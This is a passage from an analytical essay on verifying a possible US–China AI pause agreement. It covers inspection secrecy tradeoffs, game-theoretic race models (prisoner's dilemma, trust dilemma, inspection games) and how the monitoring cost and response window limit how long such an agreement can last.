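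The scheme also relies on pressures that work better on companies than on governments. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for instance by making the reports part of financial disclosures. They expect this to make executives check their own companies more carefully. A government that ordered a secret run would not prosecute the company that carried it out. But companies could start using the logs and auditing methods without a treaty, and an international verifier could use them later.

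### Why proof can cost too much

Better instruments may not be enough for an agreement, because inspections also help an adversary. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. Each side needs enough access to tell whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without exposing those weaknesses. Otherwise, two states can refuse to sign a limit they both want. The problem is worst where satellites and other outside methods are insufficient and banned work happens in the same buildings as permitted work.

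*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, applies this argument to AI and begins with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but each visit would also give inspectors a chance to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about other issues, including how the inspections would work. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

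Neither number came from a technical calculation, and they differed only modestly in their chance of catching a secret test. If there had been fifty unexplained tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have had a 6% chance of reaching one secret test and seven visits 14%. The parties bargained over so few visits because each one risked exposing secrets. A rerun that revealed only a verdict would expose much less, so the parties could accept thousands.

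Bans on biological weapons are hard to verify because forbidden and permitted work look alike. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent international system of verification. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to negotiators' disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Those disputes were harder to settle because inspections could not avoid trade secrets.

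AI data centres are large and need a lot of power, like a missile base, but they also resemble a fermenter because the same chips can serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence.

### Can instruments separate the proof from the secrets?

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, each would want information about the other's chips, networks and workloads, but this could also reveal how quickly the other could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites worked for the military. Daley therefore proposes requiring "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this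 is possible against a determined state.

In theory, the network tap and trusted computers meet much of this requirement, because the operator receives a copy of everything that leaves and the amount is tiny. If each of 3,200 reruns returned only "pass" or "fail", the verifier would receive 400 bytes, while the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte. Nuclear researchers built similar devices for warhead inspections, designed to measure a warhead's radiation in private and show inspectors only whether it passed. But those devices compared one kind of measurement with a standard, while a computer that checks AI work has to run complicated programs on weights and customers' data. Cankaya notes that three decades of nuclear research produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. The proposed solution, which uses separate devices for each side, has not yet been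 tested against a serious attack.

Even a short answer can reveal a secret if the question is well chosen. A verifier could use a test meant to detect banned training to find out whether a site works for the navy. The operator could insist on reading every test first, but would then know how to prepare for it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the verifier keep its test questions secret while both sides approve the program that runs them, which would limit what the questions could extract. This would reduce, but not remove, the conflict between protecting the operator's secrets and keeping the tests unpredictable.

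Daley's objection is strongest for information that never passes through these instruments. The verifier must know how many chips a state has and where they are, and it will notice when sites shut down or expand. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, years of such records could reveal a lot, and future AI systems may extract more from them than anyone can today. Outsiders already have some of this information, as the public estimates of Huawei's and Google's sites show. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The extra loss of secrecy therefore seems tolerable for commercial data centres.

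Military data centres are harder to check, because even their location and workload may be secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to an undisclosed location. Exempting military sites would be simpler, but a government could then do banned training there.

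Secrets also become harder to protect after a failed check. A false log entry, a faulty chip or an error in the test could each cause a mismatch, and someone has to look more closely at the operator's data to find out which. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation, but has not worked out the procedure. Without an agreed procedure, the operator could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and domestic critics of the agreement could cite each unexplained mismatch as a reason to demand more access.

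## What a state gains or loses by breaking the agreement

None of the checks described so far would catch every violation, so an agreement's survival also depends on how much its members want to break it. Researchers disagree about whether a state would gain by cheating if it expected its rival to comply. Verification is easier if states wouldn't gain, because it then only has to reassure states that prefer to comply rather than deter states that want to cheat.

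### Four outcomes and their payoffs

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest game about an AI agreement, two states each decide once whether to hold back or advance, without knowing the other's decision. A payoff is the value a state places on an outcome, counting gains, losses and risks.

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | C (mutual restraint) | S (waiting while the other advances) |
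| **State advances** | T (advancing alone) | R (mutual racing) |

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the four payoffs for a state that values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and that expects half the control if both states make the same choice. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. If both hold back, each state's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If both advance, each gets 1.0. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

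An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. In this example, a state does better by advancing whether its rival holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), so the only equilibrium is mutual racing. Each state then gets 1.0, when both could have had 2.5 by holding back. A game with this order of payoffs, T > C > R > S, is a prisoner's dilemma.

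The order of the payoffs depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. If that risk were above 34% instead of 20%, T would fall below 2.5, and a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, reduce the question to one comparison. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate and take less care. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the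 added risk of catastrophe. The expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting that cost, is:

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so that g is 2, and suppose the loss from a catastrophe, c, is 1. The payoffs are then as follows, with the state's own first and its rival's second.

| Cost of 1 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
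|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating is always better. Raising the cost to 4 changes the game.

| Cost of 4 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **State accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Each state prefers mutual restraint (C) to racing alone (T), followed by mutual racing (R) and then restraint while its rival races (S), which gives the order C > T > R > S. A state races only if it fears that its rival will.

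How confident does a state have to be? Let q be the probability it gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth qC + (1 − q)S on average, and advancing is worth qT + (1 − q)R. Holding back is better when:

q > (R − S) ÷ [(C − T) + (R − S)]

A state that complies loses R − S if its rival advances and gains C − T if its rival also complies. Both are 2 in the second table, so a state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will comply. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the formula simplifies to g ÷ c, and the required confidence would fall to 10% if the loss from a catastrophe were 20. In a prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence is enough, because T exceeds C and a state therefore does better by advancing even if its rival is certain to comply.

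A state can also lower the confidence it needs by making it less harmful to fall behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who leads in AI. If such measures raised S from 0 to 1 in the second table, 33% confidence would be enough.

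In both games, states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but real states may not. In a "deadlock", each side prefers mutual racing (T > R > C > S), so neither wants an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for each round of its race. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe earn 59 each, while two who never do earn 68 each unless they lose everything. Mutual safety has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of losing everything is above 13%. A government that thought the risk from racing was much lower than that would see little reason to sign.

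### The dispute over what winning is worth

People who see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma stress the advantage of winning the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that the free world's survival would depend on getting it first. On this view, the payoff from breaking the agreement while the rival complies (T) is enormous, and complying while the rival breaks it (S) could mean the loss of national independence. The risk of catastrophe does little to change the choice if the rival would run the same risk anyway.

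*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would be decisive but argues against racing to build it. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. It would refrain only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, a project of that size would be unlikely to stay secret, and a rival that thought it could win would imply a race too close to leave anyone time for safety. A system that can defeat a superpower's military would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's democratic institutions.

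Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, a state's payoff is 10 if both states show restraint, 2 if only its rival does, 1 if neither does and 0 if it alone does. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a state that is more than 11% confident that its rival will show restraint too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

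That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Another example in the same paper assumes that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they would build it. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% confident in China's restraint. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, and including them would lower this threshold. Imperfect verification would suffice in both examples, but giving a state 90% confidence is much harder than giving it 11%.

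A state's incentive to cheat also depends on what the agreement restrains. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. A state that trusts its rival then compares only the benefit of winning with the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk exceeds 10%. The harm of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a rival that complies cannot win. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, development continues at the normal pace and somebody still comes first. An agreement that only slows development therefore preserves a reason to cheat that a complete halt would remove. One reader of the post objected that leaders may weigh the outcomes differently, since a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing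 could personally gain a lot from building it soon.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would be decisive. A state might dominate others only with a very large lead, which is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model's weights, train their own models on its answers or sabotage data centres. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. The researchers present their argument as a series of changes to the payoffs and ask readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, so the confidence levels added here are illustrative.

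| Stage of the argument | C | T | R | S | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never does better |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

In the second row, the danger of a mutual race makes the bad equilibrium worse, but a state still gains by advancing alone. The last step, which creates the trust dilemma, is the most open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise C because cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and perhaps of war. An agreement can reduce those risks only if it works, which is partly what the argument is meant to show. They consider verification and strong enforcement central if cheating is more tempting than they assume.

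Restraint can be easier when states choose repeatedly without knowing when the game will end, because each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would be a single event that ends the game. The threat therefore works best while AGI seems unlikely in the next round and cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. It weakens as AGI approaches, even though cheating matters most then.

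### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of an AI race. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. If the AI works as intended, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

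Suppose each team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The second team's payoff would then be just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is above Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ ÷ e, or at 1 if Δ ÷ e is more than 1. If enmity (e) is 1, the risk of disaster is 40% with a lead of 0.6 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

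The race is safer when the teams know less about capabilities. With two teams, μ of 1 and enmity of 1, the average disaster risk is 67% if the teams know all capabilities and 50% if they know none, not even their own. Verification could therefore add to the danger if the agreement later collapsed, because states would have learned from chip inventories how far ahead or behind they were. In this example, halving enmity reduces the risk more than withholding information does. It lowers the risk from 67% to 42% with full information, and from 50% to zero with none.

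The model gives competitors no option to stop. No outcome in it can be worse than a disaster, and a disaster cannot be worse than total defeat. The model explains why competitors cut corners, but not when they would agree to a pause.

### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add both missing elements. Two states choose between pausing for maximum safety and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four variables determine what they do:

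- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, called K here, can exceed the value of winning, which is set at 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

A pause in this model does not abolish the prize, since a state that pauses can still win later. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when:

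K ≥ [W ÷ r] × [1 − e^(−r/σ)] × P − 1

Here r is the risk that racing causes a catastrophe, P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races.

The combinations produce four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table shows the values of K that lead to each outcome, calculated from the formulas with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and the 15% risk.

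| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |
| 98% | – | Below 4.1 | – | Above 4.1 |

Near-equal rivals are the most tempted to race because cutting corners can decide the result. Racing adds 0.15 on the model's capability scale, so a laggard less than 0.15 behind can overtake a frontrunner that pauses, and the frontrunner therefore races too. If the gap is much larger, the frontrunner can be careful without being overtaken. The temptation for both to race is strongest when the gap is small but not zero, because a laggard has more reason to gamble than an equal. Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing becomes more attractive if winning matters less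 (a lower W) or the technology is more uncertain (a higher σ). For equal rivals, cutting W to 0.7 or doubling σ would each lower the threshold for a stable pause from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The 15% is based on expert surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Choosing 15% within that range is a judgement. With equal rivals and the other values unchanged, changing the 15% affects the result as follows.

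| Catastrophe risk when racing | Both race if K is | Trust is needed if K is | Both pause if K is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |
| 15% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 30% | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 21 | Above 21 |

A pause can be stable at all three risks, but at 5% this requires a state to consider losing control almost twice as bad as at 15%. The effect of risk may be stronger than this, because the model assumes that a state which takes less risk also gains less speed. If racing brought the same speed at a 5% risk as it does at 15%, the threshold for a stable pause would be 6.8 instead of 2.9. At the highest risk, few states would pause alone, because a rival that gave up so much safety would almost certainly win.

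### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

These models predict what a state would do if it held certain views, but there is little evidence of the views leaders hold. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns experts and the public rather than leaders, and the American policies that Roussel and colleagues cite come from the Biden administration.

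The Trump administration's statements suggest that it puts a high value on winning the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. In September 2026, President Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI, which is consistent with valuing a win highly.

China's position is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed China racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may concentrate on frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy. However, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, points to the Alibaba chief executive's announcement of a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion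 of investment. According to the LessWrong post, President Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though the post's author says this is hard to interpret. China's foreign ministry has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering.

A state's public statements are weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. It can exaggerate the danger to slow a rival that is ahead, or play it down to avoid limits when it is ahead itself.

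If the two governments value AGI differently, the one keener to win will determine the outcome. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe in Abraham and colleagues' model is 1.5, and the United States gains 2 from accelerating alone. China gains only 1 from doing so, because it expects to benefit almost as much from coming second as from coming first. China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, but the United States would accelerate whatever China did, and China would then do better by accelerating too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough.

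### Unequal positions, third states and companies

A pause that preserves the gap between two states is worth less to the one that is behind. In Gan's example, if the leader expected 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower's gain from cheating on a mutual pause would rise from 0.7 to 0.88. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also links unsafe choices to being behind. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it may want compensation for accepting a freeze, such as looser export controls or a share in the benefits of American AI. Looser controls would also narrow the gap, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a narrower gap can make both sides more tempted to race.

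More participants usually make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk from 67% to 83% with full information, at the values used above. Each state also needs more confidence in the others. Suppose a state benefits from restraint only if every other state holds back, and it needs to be 50% sure that they all will. If it has five rivals that decide independently, it needs to be 87% sure of each, compared with 50% for a single rival. The small number of chip suppliers reduces this problem, because the United States and China could jointly keep most other states from acquiring enough chips to matter.

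Companies within each country also compete with each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who can skip safety work to move faster. If skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is very large, unsafe work spreads whenever the chance of a ruinous accident is below 78%. Yet when that chance is above 33%, all of them would be better off if everyone worked safely. Between these two levels, sanctions that stop violators' progress solve the problem. Below 33%, sanctions mainly suppress useful innovation, a drawback that rewards for safe developers avoid in several of the scenarios. The model counts only the developer's own losses from an accident, so it understates the case for sanctions where an accident would harm everyone.

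A government can impose such sanctions on its companies, but the companies also influence what the government wants. OpenAI, for example, has opposed some regulation, including rules on copyrighted material, arguing that it would hurt the United States in the race with China. A president who faces voters every four years may also give more weight to a quick lead than to a possible later catastrophe. A state can therefore break an agreement that serves its long-term interest because the people who decide have different interests.

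## How much monitoring is enough to deter a violation

A state that would gain by advancing alone may still comply if its rival is likely enough to find out in time. The probability of detection needed depends on the state's payoffs from mutual restraint, advancing alone and mutual racing. In the most fully worked example, a 32% chance is enough. But as chips accumulate, detection must come sooner to be useful, and after about a year and a half the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

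### The required chance of detection

Suppose the rival complies and has a probability p of detecting a violation in time to respond. If it does, it starts racing too, and the violator gets R. Otherwise the violator gets T. On average a violation is worth pR + (1 − p)T, and complying is at least as good when:

p ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

In Gan's example, T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0, so the required probability of detection is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. In Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the same payoffs are 7, 6 and 5, so the required probability is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. In a trust dilemma, T is below C, so deterrence requires no detection.

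Better detection is one of several ways to meet the condition for deterrence. In Gan's example, a 22% chance of detection would be enough if a violator detected by its rival also faced sanctions worth 1. A more dangerous race also lowers the required probability. In the first two rows of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, it drops from 50% to 33% as R falls from 2 to 1.

### Older models of inspection

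Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who thinks only about money buys a ticket if the fine multiplied by the chance of a check is at least the fare. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check one passenger in twenty. In the arms control version, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. It complies if the chance of escaping detection is below 1 ÷ (1 + d/b). Replacing d with T − C and b with C − R gives the formula above.

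False alarms complicate this result. If they harm both sides, an inspector who expects compliance prefers not to inspect, and a state that expects no inspections prefers to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus finds that the inspector then skips some inspections and the state sometimes cheats. The inspector can remedy this by publicly committing to inspect every time and announcing how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector chooses the lowest false-alarm rate at which cheating no longer benefits the state. Avenhaus and Morton Canty devoted a chapter of their book on verification, *Inspector Leadership* (1996), to such announcements. An AI agreement could make the commitment credible by fixing inspection rates in its text, so that nobody could quietly reduce them after a few uneventful years.

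*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods while the other side counts them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side complies as long as visits remain. A yearly quota, like the three or seven visits discussed in the 1963 test-ban talks, could therefore stop deterring violations once inspectors have used it up.

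Early detection also matters, because a violation usually gains more the longer it continues. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes the stated aim of nuclear safeguards as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". One of its models can be read as a year with a thorough December inspection, which finds any violation, and one surprise inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the surprise inspection, a violation that began in January would last twelve months. If the inspectors choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violator can keep a violation going for at most 5.5 months on average. This rises to six months if the violator can see whether the surprise inspection has already happened.

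### Detection within the response window

Detection can come too late even if it is certain. The response window is the time a state has to respond to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. Gan adds this window and the cost of monitoring to the game.

A leader and a follower agree to pause, and both pay for monitoring of intensity m, which is the average number of findings per month while somebody is cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the required probability of detection, the parties need:

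m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

In the example, the logarithm is 0.383 and the window is initially 12 months, so the parties need 0.0319 findings a month. Although the average wait for a finding at that rate is about 31 months, the chance of one within the window is 32%, which is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

There is also an upper limit, because a state will join only if monitoring costs less than it gains from the agreement:

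m ≤ (C − R) ÷ cost per unit of m

Each state gains 1.5 from mutual restraint: 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for a rate of one finding a month, so neither state would pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. The required monitoring initially costs 0.86, more than half the gain, but still leaves each state with a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

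Detection deters a violation only if the other state would respond. In this model, that state responds by resuming the race, which gives it a payoff of 1.0. It would get 0.6 (the payoff S) if it kept waiting, so its threat to resume racing is credible.

Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating may not be enough to prevent it. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the parties would need about 0.19 findings a month at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what each gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection. They could afford to reduce the success rate to 10% only if the cost per unit fell from 27 to about 8.

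### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower in the example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

While both sides observe a pause, their AI doesn't improve, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every twelve months. A side that breaks the pause later therefore has more chips to close the same gap.

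| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection stays at 32%, but the verifier has a shrinking window in which to achieve it. In month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months, the agreement is worth no more to either state than racing. Monitoring could still deter a violation in month 24, but neither state would be willing to pay for it.

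The table gives the last month in which the agreement can survive. That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a state needs to restart its own programme after a finding of a violation.

| Monitoring cost | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

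The model's range ends at 31.8 because the example's 36-month pause would then finish before a violator could catch up. Some proposals call for a much longer pause. In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

Slower growth in compute would make the agreement last longer. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only to month 10.9. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the time to respond would not shrink. Gan takes the growth as given, but an agreement could cap chip production, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. In this model, a cap would preserve the time to respond and save inspectors the work of tracking new chips, but the verifier would also have to rule out secret production.

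### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower that depends less on copying catches up faster. One that was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two states would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

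If both states have equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. At the example's monitoring cost, no agreement can work if a six-month lead is decisive. An agreement can last to month 5.7 if a decisive lead is nine months, to month 12.4 if it is a year, and to month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

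The limit also depends on how each side expects to fare in a race. If the leader expected 55% of strategic control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from restraint, and the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9. If the follower expected 55%, the limit would rise to month 25.7.

The United States and China have very different amounts of compute, so they look more like the main example than like equals. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 12 months for the catch-up time, but Scher and colleagues think the United States might be able to pause for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If six months is right, the window is too short from the start unless monitoring is cheaper than in the example.

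### Matched safety research

The parties could extend the agreement by making restraint more valuable. Gan considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking both the research and the pause. In the simulation, this rule lowers the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Cutting the 10% risk assumed in the game by the same proportion raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The temptation to cheat falls, so a 27% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation, and each state is willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement can then last until month 25.5. The extra time disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

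The game applies a percentage from the simulation to an invented probability, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The effect requires that the safety research be useful and that inspectors can tell it apart from work that makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define this distinction precisely.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's values for survival and strategic control are only illustrative, and changing them can change the results a lot. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 50%, and the agreement would last just under 11 months. How much a government values strategic control therefore matters about as much as the quality of the monitoring.

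States want an agreement more when they think a race would be dangerous, but if racing is the only punishment for a violation, too much perceived danger makes the threat to race unbelievable. In the scenario behind the simulations, a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the game. At 80%, a state that discovered a violation would rather let its rival win than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter a violation. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement works until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately, at month 0.1.

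The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only the final result counted, cheating would have gained the follower nothing decisive. The short windows matter if a state could use a temporary lead, for example to attack its rival's computer networks.

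Three other simplifications make an agreement look easier than it would be. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, so no state can restart the race over a false alarm or dismiss a true one. It counts only the resources spent on monitoring, although inspections can also expose secrets. If each state lost secrets worth 0.3, a fifth of the gain from restraint, the agreement would end around month 12 instead of 18.9. The model also assumes that spending rises in proportion to the amount of monitoring, with no initial investment. Harack and colleagues expect that some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need major spending on verification equipment before they could start. Large initial spending would use up part of the gain before the pause began.

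In Gan's analysis, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is affordable and sufficient. A state should comply if it expects its rival to comply, but if it expects the rival to cheat, it does better by cheating too, because it might not detect the violation in time. Monitoring therefore makes compliance possible, but each government still needs a reason to expect it of the other at the start. The analysis covers a single round of decisions, though, and regular renewals of the agreement could make restraint easier.

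### Running chips, locked chips and a full halt

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a month's delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so it matters what condition the chips are kept in during an agreement. If they keep running permitted work, a state can quickly switch them to forbidden work, either to cheat or to respond to cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report by Onni Aarne and James Petrie on adding security processors to AI chips, addresses part of this question.

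In a simple model, a state values a working agreement at 1, victory in a race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 multiplied by the violator's chance of winning. This is less than the value of keeping the agreement if the chance of winning is below about 74%. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50% because the other side starts racing almost at once.

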